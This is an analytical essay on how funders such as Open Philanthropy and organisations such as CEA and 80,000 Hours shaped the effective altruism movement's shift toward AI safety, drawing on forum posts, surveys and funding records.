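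In 2025 the Bay Area conference returned to the general format. In a reply beneath *Announcing EA Global 2025*, Harling (2024) gave two reasons: CEA wanted to concentrate on principles-first community building, which puts promoting EA's way of choosing causes ahead of promoting any one cause, and most attendees would have come without the special focus. For 2026, EA Global again described its conferences in general terms, as serving people who work on "EA-aligned issues".

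Robinson had become CEA's chief executive about two weeks after the Bay Area event, but he wrote in August 2024 that most of its money still came from the same catastrophic-risk team. The funder's enthusiasm was therefore not enough to keep the special format once CEA's managers preferred another. But the funder lost very little from the reversal. If nine in ten attendees would probably have come anyway, a general conference would reach nearly the same people, and the 2023 figures suggest that existential risk would still have the largest share of the programme.

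### CEA's current policy

A better test would be whether CEA could spend this money on a cause its funder did not favour. Robinson thought he would probably be wrong to use the catastrophic-risk team's grants for a conference purely about animal welfare. He also said CEA must show progress on the measures its funders care about to get more money. So although CEA could drop a single-cause event that its main donor liked, it could not easily replace it with one for another cause. Robinson wanted more varied funding and more events on animals and global health, but he expected other donors to pay less for community building.

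The policy he set out in that post is still in force. He wrote that "EA is not AI safety", nor is it longtermism or charitable giving. CEA would promote principles such as impartiality and an honest search for the truth, and let people apply them. But he expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other cause. He said that staff opinion, funders and the views of people who have thought hard about priorities influenced that choice. In an informal 2023 survey, staff had most often picked existential risk as a key priority.

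Robinson shared the worry about selected experts. In CEA's own work, he said, surveys of the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting of leading figures in the movement, might justify more emphasis on existential risk, which would then affect who was invited the next time. But he refused to adopt the wider membership's priorities instead, because he saw the community as "CEA's team, not its customers" and because members had not all studied the question equally.

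A commenter on Zach Robinson's post pointed out that his three influences are not independent, because what CEA can get funding for affects who wants to work there, and those employees then decide which experts to trust. They also observed that the importance of existential risk did not rise when Sam Bankman-Fried started giving money away or fall when his fraud came to light. They proposed that CEA tell newcomers early on when practical considerations, such as funding, shape the balance between causes, and that funders not judge general community builders by the causes their recruits choose. On the second proposal, Dalton had said in 2022 that CEA took care to keep cause preferences out of its measures of success.

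CEA kept to the policy when 80,000 Hours moved further toward AI. Oscar, CEA's chief of staff, repeated Robinson's words in a statement and said the approach was unchanged. In their 2025–26 strategy, Zach and Oscar called their renewed commitment "a doubling down on the status quo". The phrase is accurate, and it will disappoint anyone who hoped "principles-first" meant a new balance between causes.

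### Open Philanthropy and the student groups

Open Philanthropy's influence on student groups is easier to see, because from 2022 it made most of the decisions itself. When it took over university funding from CEA and the EA Infrastructure Fund, it widened the rules. Bergal and Zabel explained that the new University Group Organizer Fellowship would support groups on longtermism, existential risk, AI safety, rationality and forecasting, at any university in the world. The fellowship, which was paid for from the longtermist budget, would still fund effective altruism groups, including ones mainly concerned with present-day problems.

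Zabel justified the change by arguing that effective altruism might be an inefficient way to recruit. Most people in longtermist work, including her colleagues, had arrived through EA's philosophical arguments, so they had built a path for others like themselves. She thought people who came fresh to the evidence about AI would find this strategy "pretty niche and overly conjunctive", meaning it relied on too many steps going right, and that most would instead try to raise awareness of AI among the relevant groups. Many people already think human extinction would be terrible and need no philosophical argument to want to prevent it. She also thought EA's associations with cost-effectiveness and the global poor were not obviously the best ones for longtermist projects.

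The separate AI safety groups complicate the charge of steering. If Open Philanthropy had only wanted to turn EA groups into AI safety groups, it would have had little reason to build separate ones. On the other hand, it gave students a way into AI safety that didn't involve comparing it with malaria or farmed animals, and it set up no equivalent programme for those causes.

The writers took questions for several days, mostly about eligibility and pay. Bergal said that if she had to choose, she would prefer organisers who cared more about the truth to more ambitious ones. She also preferred a small core of members having serious discussions to a constant effort to attract more people. When a reader noticed that her criteria did not require organisers to care about their group's goals, she added that requirement. The related Century Fellowship offered promising young people at least $100,000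 a year. Asked who would judge whether it was worth the money, Bergal said it would probably be someone on her own team, who would share the review with Karnofsky.

Zabel worried that higher pay would attract people who only pretended to share the team's aims. This worry is in tension with the promise to fund groups of every kind, since an organiser who cared most about global poverty might reasonably wonder whether to say so. By then the team had funded 47 of the 78 organisers it had assessed, but it did not say how many of the 78, or of the 47, ran groups focused on present-day causes. Open Philanthropy later defined the fellowship's subject as preventing global catastrophic risks and listed effective altruism among topics that also included AI, biosecurity and forecasting.

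A former group leader also raised a practical objection, that leadership often passes to students of 18 or 19, who may feel presumptuous asking for pay for altruistic work. Bergal replied that anyone who organised for more than five hours a semester should strongly consider applying, even if they would have done it unpaid, because pay generally improved the work and made organising look worthwhile to others.

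### Stanford and the Washington Post

In July 2023 the Washington Post reported on AI safety at Stanford, in an article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*. The article put Open Philanthropy's spending on a "pipeline" of people to fight rogue AI at nearly half a billion dollars. Student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half.

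Gertler, by then working for Open Philanthropy, replied in the comments on *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, posted by Lizka (2023). He accepted the half-billion figure as an eight-year total for AI if effective altruism and existential-risk grants were counted as mostly about AI. But he said that under 5% of it, less than about $25 million, had gone to student activities, and that only a full-time organiser in an expensive city might get $80,000. One typical American group spent about $7,500, mainly on food, books and an annual retreat. His corrections make the salaries look less extravagant, but they also show the funder treating its EA grants as largely AI spending when it suited the calculation.

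The main student in the article was Gabriel Mukobi, who cared most about animal welfare when he joined Stanford's effective altruism club and at first found the danger from AI hard to believe. He changed his mind as AI improved, and founded a campus AI safety group in 2022. He planned to "funnel" the most promising students toward careers in the field and to avoid seeking out professors who did not share the group's concerns. His email advertising a seminar on AI safety mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism, but it stated plainly that the subject was AI and that failure might mean human extinction. Students therefore knew which cause they were being asked to consider.

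Open Philanthropy also gave more than $1.5 million to two Stanford professors, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, to launch an initiative on existential risk. They had begun developing their course on human extinction in 2018, before the grant, and it covered pandemics, climate change and nuclear winter as well as AI. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University* grant page records $250,000 for student education on these risks in December 2019, after a review by Zabel. By 2023 Luby had rearranged his lessons to emphasise the dangers of AI, while Edwards still thought climate change was the greater threat.

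34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in April that effective altruism puts more effort into preventing extinction by AI than into global health and poverty. This description is more accurate for campus recruitment than for donations.

### Who pays for student groups now

Open Philanthropy gave up this role in two stages. In December 2024, Rose announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that CEA would resume funding effective altruism groups, while his team would keep funding AI safety groups. He explained that small grants to students took a lot of attention and that CEA already trained and advised EA organisers. He said that neither his team nor Good Ventures thought less of EA groups.

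He also ended stipends for undergraduates in both kinds of group. His team's surveys had found that pay increased organisers' motivation and working hours, but that other students often viewed it unfavourably. Oliver Habryka, who runs the charity Lightcone Infrastructure, objected that a movement devoted to cost-effectiveness was giving up useful spending to look frugal. One organiser said a part-time grant had allowed her to start her group without taking another job, and she feared that only well-off students would now be able to lead one. Other readers suggested keeping stipends for those who needed them.

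The Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) agreed to cover expenses such as snacks, banners and retreats, and had already taken over paying the two full-time EA organisers. It did not offer to pay part-time organisers, but said it would study whether to do so. It suspended expense payments in June and July 2025 and resumed them in August, according to its *Apply now Group Support Grants are back* (2025).

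In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, a charity founded the year before to bring people into the field. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, promised those groups funding and mentors. Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* page still directs EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos.

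Kairos has since grown quickly, and its fellowship for group organisers has gone from 15 people a semester to more than 100. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, which also covers research training, workshops and new organisations. Some of the demand comes from developments in AI. Applications to its research programme rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants cited recent events such as the release of Claude Mythos, a powerful AI model. But Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving, and Bergal in particular, for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its expansion. The funder's influence is open in this case, and students can see from a group's name that it is about AI.

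## Surveys and career accounts: who went to work on AI safety

Open Philanthropy tried to learn how its grants affected people's careers by surveying the kind of people it hoped to recruit. Rose's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021) reports the answers of 217 people, most of whom worked on longtermist problems or wanted to. To find them, Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in AI safety, biosecurity, community building and similar fields to recommend candidates whose careers looked especially valuable. As a guide, advisers were to recommend someone if they would rather give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation than have the field lose that person. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200. The survey took perhaps three hours, and about 90% responded.

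Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, then chose up to four items that mattered most. According to Open Philanthropy, about 45–50% of these choices were clearly connected with effective altruism or neighbouring ideas. The rest included supportive families and naturally altruistic temperaments. Respondents then rated 34 organisations, writings and groups that the funder had listed. *Introduction & Takeaways* names 80,000 Hours, CEA, EA groups and the Future of Humanity Institute among the strongest influences, along with the writings of the philosophers Peter Singer and Nick Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Most of CEA's credit came from EA Global and its sister conferences, EAGx. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit that went to groups.

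Rose announced no change in grantmaking with the results, but the team's research contributed to Claire Zabel's later shift from evaluating old grants to creating new programmes. On average, survey respondents had first heard of these ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age. Rose found this a persuasive case for reaching people younger, even after allowing for faulty memories. In 2022, Zabel expected her team to do more with high-school students.

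The team ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya Bergal reported results from it in March 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Of the 329 respondents, 60% named, without prompting, at least one programme her team was funding among their top four influences. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and EA Global or EAGx (12%). Bergal used the results to argue that recruitment is badly underrated, and that many new hires at AI safety organisations would achieve more by helping to found or lead a recruitment project.

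Both surveys are much weaker evidence about people who did not end up in this work, and Rose said the 2020 survey was "primarily data about success stories". Suppose that, without an EA group, one student would have become a management consultant and another would have worked on malaria vaccines. If both joined a group and went into AI safety, both might credit the group, and the funder would count two successes. A third student who wanted to work on malaria, but left because the group mostly discussed AI, would never have received the questionnaire. To count the people diverted or put off, a researcher would have to follow everyone who joined and ask what each would otherwise have done.

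The choice of respondents also affected which organisations ranked highest. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* was open to the whole movement and drew about ten times as many people. It also asked what had most helped respondents to have a positive impact, and the most common answers were personal contacts, 80,000 Hours, GiveWell and local groups. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, is missing from Rose's list of the strongest influences.

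### Zabel's case for recruiting on existential risk

Zabel's doubts about using effective altruism to recruit people extended beyond student groups. *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023) contains a memo she had written for a retreat the previous summer, which she said reflected her own view and not Open Philanthropy's. She urged recruiters who already put existential risk first to talk more about that risk and the technologies behind it, and less about effective altruism and longtermism.

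She argued, as she had when making the case for separate AI safety groups, that people new to the evidence would simply warn others of the danger. Warning people had become easier since 2012 because AI had advanced so visibly, and by 2023 she considered that progress the most important change. COVID-19 had also made engineered pandemics easier to take seriously and shown that respected institutions could cope badly.

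Her essay is some of the best evidence for the charge of steering. As head of the funder's recruitment programme, she wrote that it felt "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism first when recruiters wanted and expected them to end up somewhere more specific. She also acknowledged that some people working on poverty and animals felt longtermists were harming their reputations and taking over places they valued, including EA Global.

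Zabel's remedy answers the complaint about labelling, because nobody who joins a course or student group that says it is about existential risk can feel misled about the cause. But it doesn't help critics who want the movement to bring more people into global health, and it could make that harder by moving money away from general EA groups. Zabel wanted to keep the EA route strong and proposed only a "medium-sized reallocation" for a few years.

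Ollie Base offered mild pushback, partly to set a norm, because people have an incentive not to disagree with funders. He suggested that if the movement had fixed its message in the early 2010s, when donating to effective charities looked like the best opportunity, it might have taken much longer to notice existential risk. Jelle Donders argued that people who care about finding the best cause will work on existential risk as long as it is the best, while people recruited for that one cause have less reason to reconsider. Nick Laing doubted that fear of extinction would inspire lifelong commitment without a philosophy behind it, but was happy for someone to test the idea.

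Zabel had already conceded that she knew relatively few people whom the existential-risk message alone had drawn into full-time work on AI or biosecurity. The growth of Kairos and the AI safety groups since then suggests she was right that many would take up the work without the philosophy. It is harder to tell whether they will change course if the evidence changes, as Donders wanted, and few of them have had time to face that choice.

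### 80,000 Hours turns to advanced AI

80,000 Hours narrowed its work much further than Zabel had proposed. In March 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the charity would concentrate on helping people manage the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. The staff thought AI companies might build AGI by 2030, far sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. They also wanted to send people into the field before governments settled the laws and norms around AGI. The version on the charity's own website, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), now gives the date as "within the next decade", because the staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

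Existing articles would stay online, and the job board would still list work on other problems, though those listings would have to meet a higher bar. Readers could expect no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. The charity would do little or no research into careers in other causes, and it admitted that this would leave those causes more neglected.

Neither version of the announcement mentions funders as a reason, but 80,000 Hours is among the largest grantees of Bergal's team and would have been unlikely to disclose such a motive. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, the year Open Philanthropy's grants to the movement began, so the belief probably did not come from the money, though the funding may have made it easier to act on. A charity that depended on donors to animal welfare would have risked its income by dropping that cause.

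Some readers who shared 80,000 Hours' concern about AI still objected. One asked the charity to put the new work under a separate name, because newer projects could not soon match the trust and search rankings it had built over thirteen years. Another, who worked on AI full-time, commented beneath the charity's announcement that most people in the movement did not consider existential risk the top cause. About 30% of EA Survey respondents had said they would not have joined the movement if it had not focused on their top cause.

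Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that they had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that the existing site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined from CEA, agreed that the change might be a mistake, since it could shrink the audience, rest on a wrong estimate of the danger, or harm the movement that supplied many of the charity's readers. She still admired the charity for acting on its beliefs. A colleague added that 80,000 Hours had long given existential risk a higher priority than the movement as a whole did, and that this had influenced the movement, for the better in the colleague's view. So at least some of the pressure toward AI came from a grantee whose staff had themselves concluded that AI was urgent.

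80,000 Hours referred people with other interests to Probably Good, which gives career advice across many causes, and to Animal Advocacy Careers. One member of the movement now sends people to Probably Good by default, saying it has taken over general career guidance. But newcomers have to know to look for it, and 80,000 Hours is still much better known.

### The donor's complaint and the survey's answer

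The former donor who had stopped considering 80,000 Hours for donations, partly over AI, explained his reasoning in the comments on CEARCH's funding report. He did not dispute that 80,000 Hours had enormous influence, but he doubted that it did good, and he used two hypothetical people to show why.

The donor described two people, Alice and Bob, and said he had met far more people like them in recent years, though he allowed that his circle might be unrepresentative. Alice decides to give part of her income to effective charities. Then 80,000 Hours convinces her that her career matters far more than her donations, but she can't get any of the jobs it recommends, and she ends up doing neither. Bob is doing valuable work on another cause. He defers to the movement's apparent consensus and takes a well-paid AI job that suits him slightly less, though he can't say how the job helps.

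Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that it was reasonable to disagree with the charity about AI, and that the charity might encourage some people to give too little weight to how well a job suits them. She said it was willing to change its priorities if it learned enough. The donor doubted this, because he thought an employee who lost confidence in AI safety would probably leave and the organisation would carry on as before. Koehler called this a good question and said she wanted to think about it more. In a later exchange about the 2025 change, she said she would love to see more research comparing causes, and that it was hard to stay open to new evidence while concentrating enough to be effective.

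A researcher on the EA Survey offered figures that seem to support the charge against Open Philanthropy. The 2022 survey asked respondents to rate each cause from one to five.

| Rating in the 2022 EA Survey | People recruited by 80,000 Hours | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty, 5 out of 5 | 28.6% | 28.7% |
| Global poverty, 4 out of 5 | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| Animal welfare, 5 out of 5 | 9.6% | 11.8% |
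| Animal welfare, 4 out of 5 | 26.0% | 30.1% |

People who found the movement through 80,000 Hours were almost exactly as likely as others to give global poverty the top rating, and somewhat less likely to rate animal welfare highly. The charity also recruited 12.5% of those who gave poverty the top rating, more than any source except personal contacts. This is good evidence that, up to 2022, 80,000 Hours was bringing in many people who cared about poverty.

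The survey would capture little of what happened to Bob. He already belonged to the movement when 80,000 Hours changed his mind, so the survey would count him as recruited by someone else. He might also still give global poverty five out of five while working on AI, because respondents could give the top rating to several causes. The figures measure opinions, not the jobs the donor was complaining about. They also cover people who joined in any year and stayed long enough to answer, and they predate the 2025 change.

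### Other explanations for the shift

People who stay in the movement tend to move toward longtermism, whatever brought them in. Rethink Priorities found in 2020 that global poverty was still the highest-rated cause overall, but that respondents who said they were more engaged gave more support to longtermist causes. Global poverty had lost support since earlier surveys, while animal welfare and AI risk had gained support.

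Open Philanthropy's money could have contributed to this pattern by paying for the events and courses that engaged members attend. People might also become longtermists because they spend more time with the arguments and find them convincing. The pattern could even appear without anyone changing their mind, if the members who care most about poverty are gradually leaving, as some critics of the handbook suspected. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and even the trend across years could come from changes in who belongs to the movement. The researcher who supplied the 2022 figures thought that respondents usually begin with present-day causes and become more longtermist over time, which suggests that at least some people change their minds.

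The career stories Bergal collected show this happening. Ryan, who now co-leads MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, began with climate activism, moved to modelling nuclear winter, and turned to AI after reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. He helped run an EA group at the University of Queensland during those years. Catherine argued about AI safety with friends from Oxford's EA group, became interested, and eventually applied to work at Open Philanthropy. Aric found GiveWell in his late teens and began to take AI seriously at a workshop in 2022.

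In these stories, the effects of argument and funding are hard to separate. A book or a friend changed someone's mind, but often the person had met the friend at a group or been invited to a workshop by the group's members. Bergal also chose people whose work she admired, so the stories are examples of successful recruitment and can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

Others needed little persuasion. Max was convinced in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but did not know that anyone was working on making it safe. Adam thought superintelligence would be frightening but distant until he joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group, and he grew more worried as language models improved. The funded programmes seem mainly to have given them training, colleagues and jobs.

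Progress in AI explains much of the recent growth, but probably not all of it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the growth to advanced language models, but argues that the field would have grown far less without deliberate recruitment. Its main evidence is the funder's survey, in which many respondents credited 80,000 Hours itself, so both the charity and its funder had an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, because news about AI can worry millions of people, but few of them will find a research mentor or a first job in AI safety unless someone organises these opportunities.

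AI progress is a weaker explanation for the earlier shift. Support for work on AI risk was already rising in the EA Survey by 2020, two years before ChatGPT made the subject familiar to the public. Persuasion within the movement, the people it attracted and the organisations it could afford to run probably mattered more then than events outside it.

### Critics who worry about AI

Some critics accept that AI is the most important problem and think the recruitment made it worse. The former donor reported a common view that 80,000 Hours had done more than any other organisation to bring people from effective altruism into work on AI capabilities, which makes the systems more powerful. He did not hold this view, but thought it explained why some donors who put AI first would not fund the charity. Koehler said she worried about this a lot and the charity could be wrong. It had consulted people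 in the field, some of whom opposed taking such jobs at all, and decided that working at an AI company was sometimes a good idea, depending on the role.

Open Philanthropy counted some moves to AI companies as successes. In 2020, its advisers scored the expected value of each survey respondent's career from a longtermist perspective, and OpenAI's employees tended to score highly. One of Bergal's success stories, Gabe, led Harvard's AI safety group before several people convinced him to join OpenAI. Some of these employees surely worked on safety, and a safety researcher inside a leading company may prevent harm that no outsider could. But counting such jobs as successes doesn't show whether they made AI safer. Bergal accepted that recruitment can do harm, for instance by empowering people who make the field worse, though she judged the overall effect very positive.

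Yudkowsky complained that Open Philanthropy had spread too little alarm about AI. In December 2025 he wrote on the EA Forum that the funder and effective altruists at Oxford had promoted mistaken estimates of when powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin, and that these estimates had determined where the money went. His main examples came from Open Philanthropy's own researchers. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra gave a median estimate of about 30 years until human-level AI, and Joe Carlsmith later estimated the risk of catastrophe at around 5%. Yudkowsky asked for evidence, other than private disagreement or invitations to speak, that anyone with shorter timelines and greater fear of ruin had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT.

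Recollections in the replies undermine the claim that Oxford held a single, complacent view of when AI would arrive, but they leave open which views decided grants. One participant recalled that Ord's median in 2017 was 15 years. Another had run an exercise that year with eight people, many of them well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, whose median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. Those forecasts look much better now than a 30-year median. A third participant thought that people around Open Philanthropy had generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

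If Yudkowsky is right, Open Philanthropy used its influence to make the movement less worried about AI than it should have been, which is nearly the opposite of what critics from global health and animal welfare allege. Both claims could be partly right, since a funder can draw people into AI safety while leading them to underestimate the dangers of AI.

### Who still gains from the community

In 2026 a member who did not work on AI safety argued on the EA Forum that the movement had stopped being useful to people like them. The writer said that many had spent years building careers in other fields, often on the movement's advice from a decade earlier, and did not plan to start over. The people they met at EA Global could rarely help with their work, and some looked down on it. The writer suggested that someone with time for two conferences a year might do better to attend ones on global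 health, and also said that funding for causes other than AI safety had dried up.

Another participant showed that this last claim was wrong. Coefficient Giving had increased its support for GiveWell, and Founders Pledge had moved $140 million in 2024, up from $25 million in 2022. Charity Entrepreneurship was starting more charities each year. Probably Good had listed 148 jobs in four days and classed only ten as AI safety. The writer admitted overstating the claim but said that fellowships and small grants for individuals felt much scarcer than they had five years earlier. The other participant replied with a list of programmes and mentoring schemes open to applicants.

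The funding figures refute the claim that other causes are short of money or jobs. They aren't evidence against the complaint about conferences, because a large grant to GiveWell doesn't help a mid-career health researcher find useful people to talk to at EA Global. A third participant thought the movement had never offered specialists much that they couldn't get from their own fields. This participant saw it as mainly for people choosing a field, and for keeping up the motivation and broad knowledge of those who had already chosen.

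The writer felt pushed aside but still thought that the average student who discovers effective altruism today should work on AI, broadly defined. The writer had no career in AI and had a grievance about the movement's focus on it, so had little reason to say this other than finding the arguments convincing. Another member strongly disagreed, saying that the case for AI safety was highly speculative and that its job market was so crowded that one more applicant would add very little.
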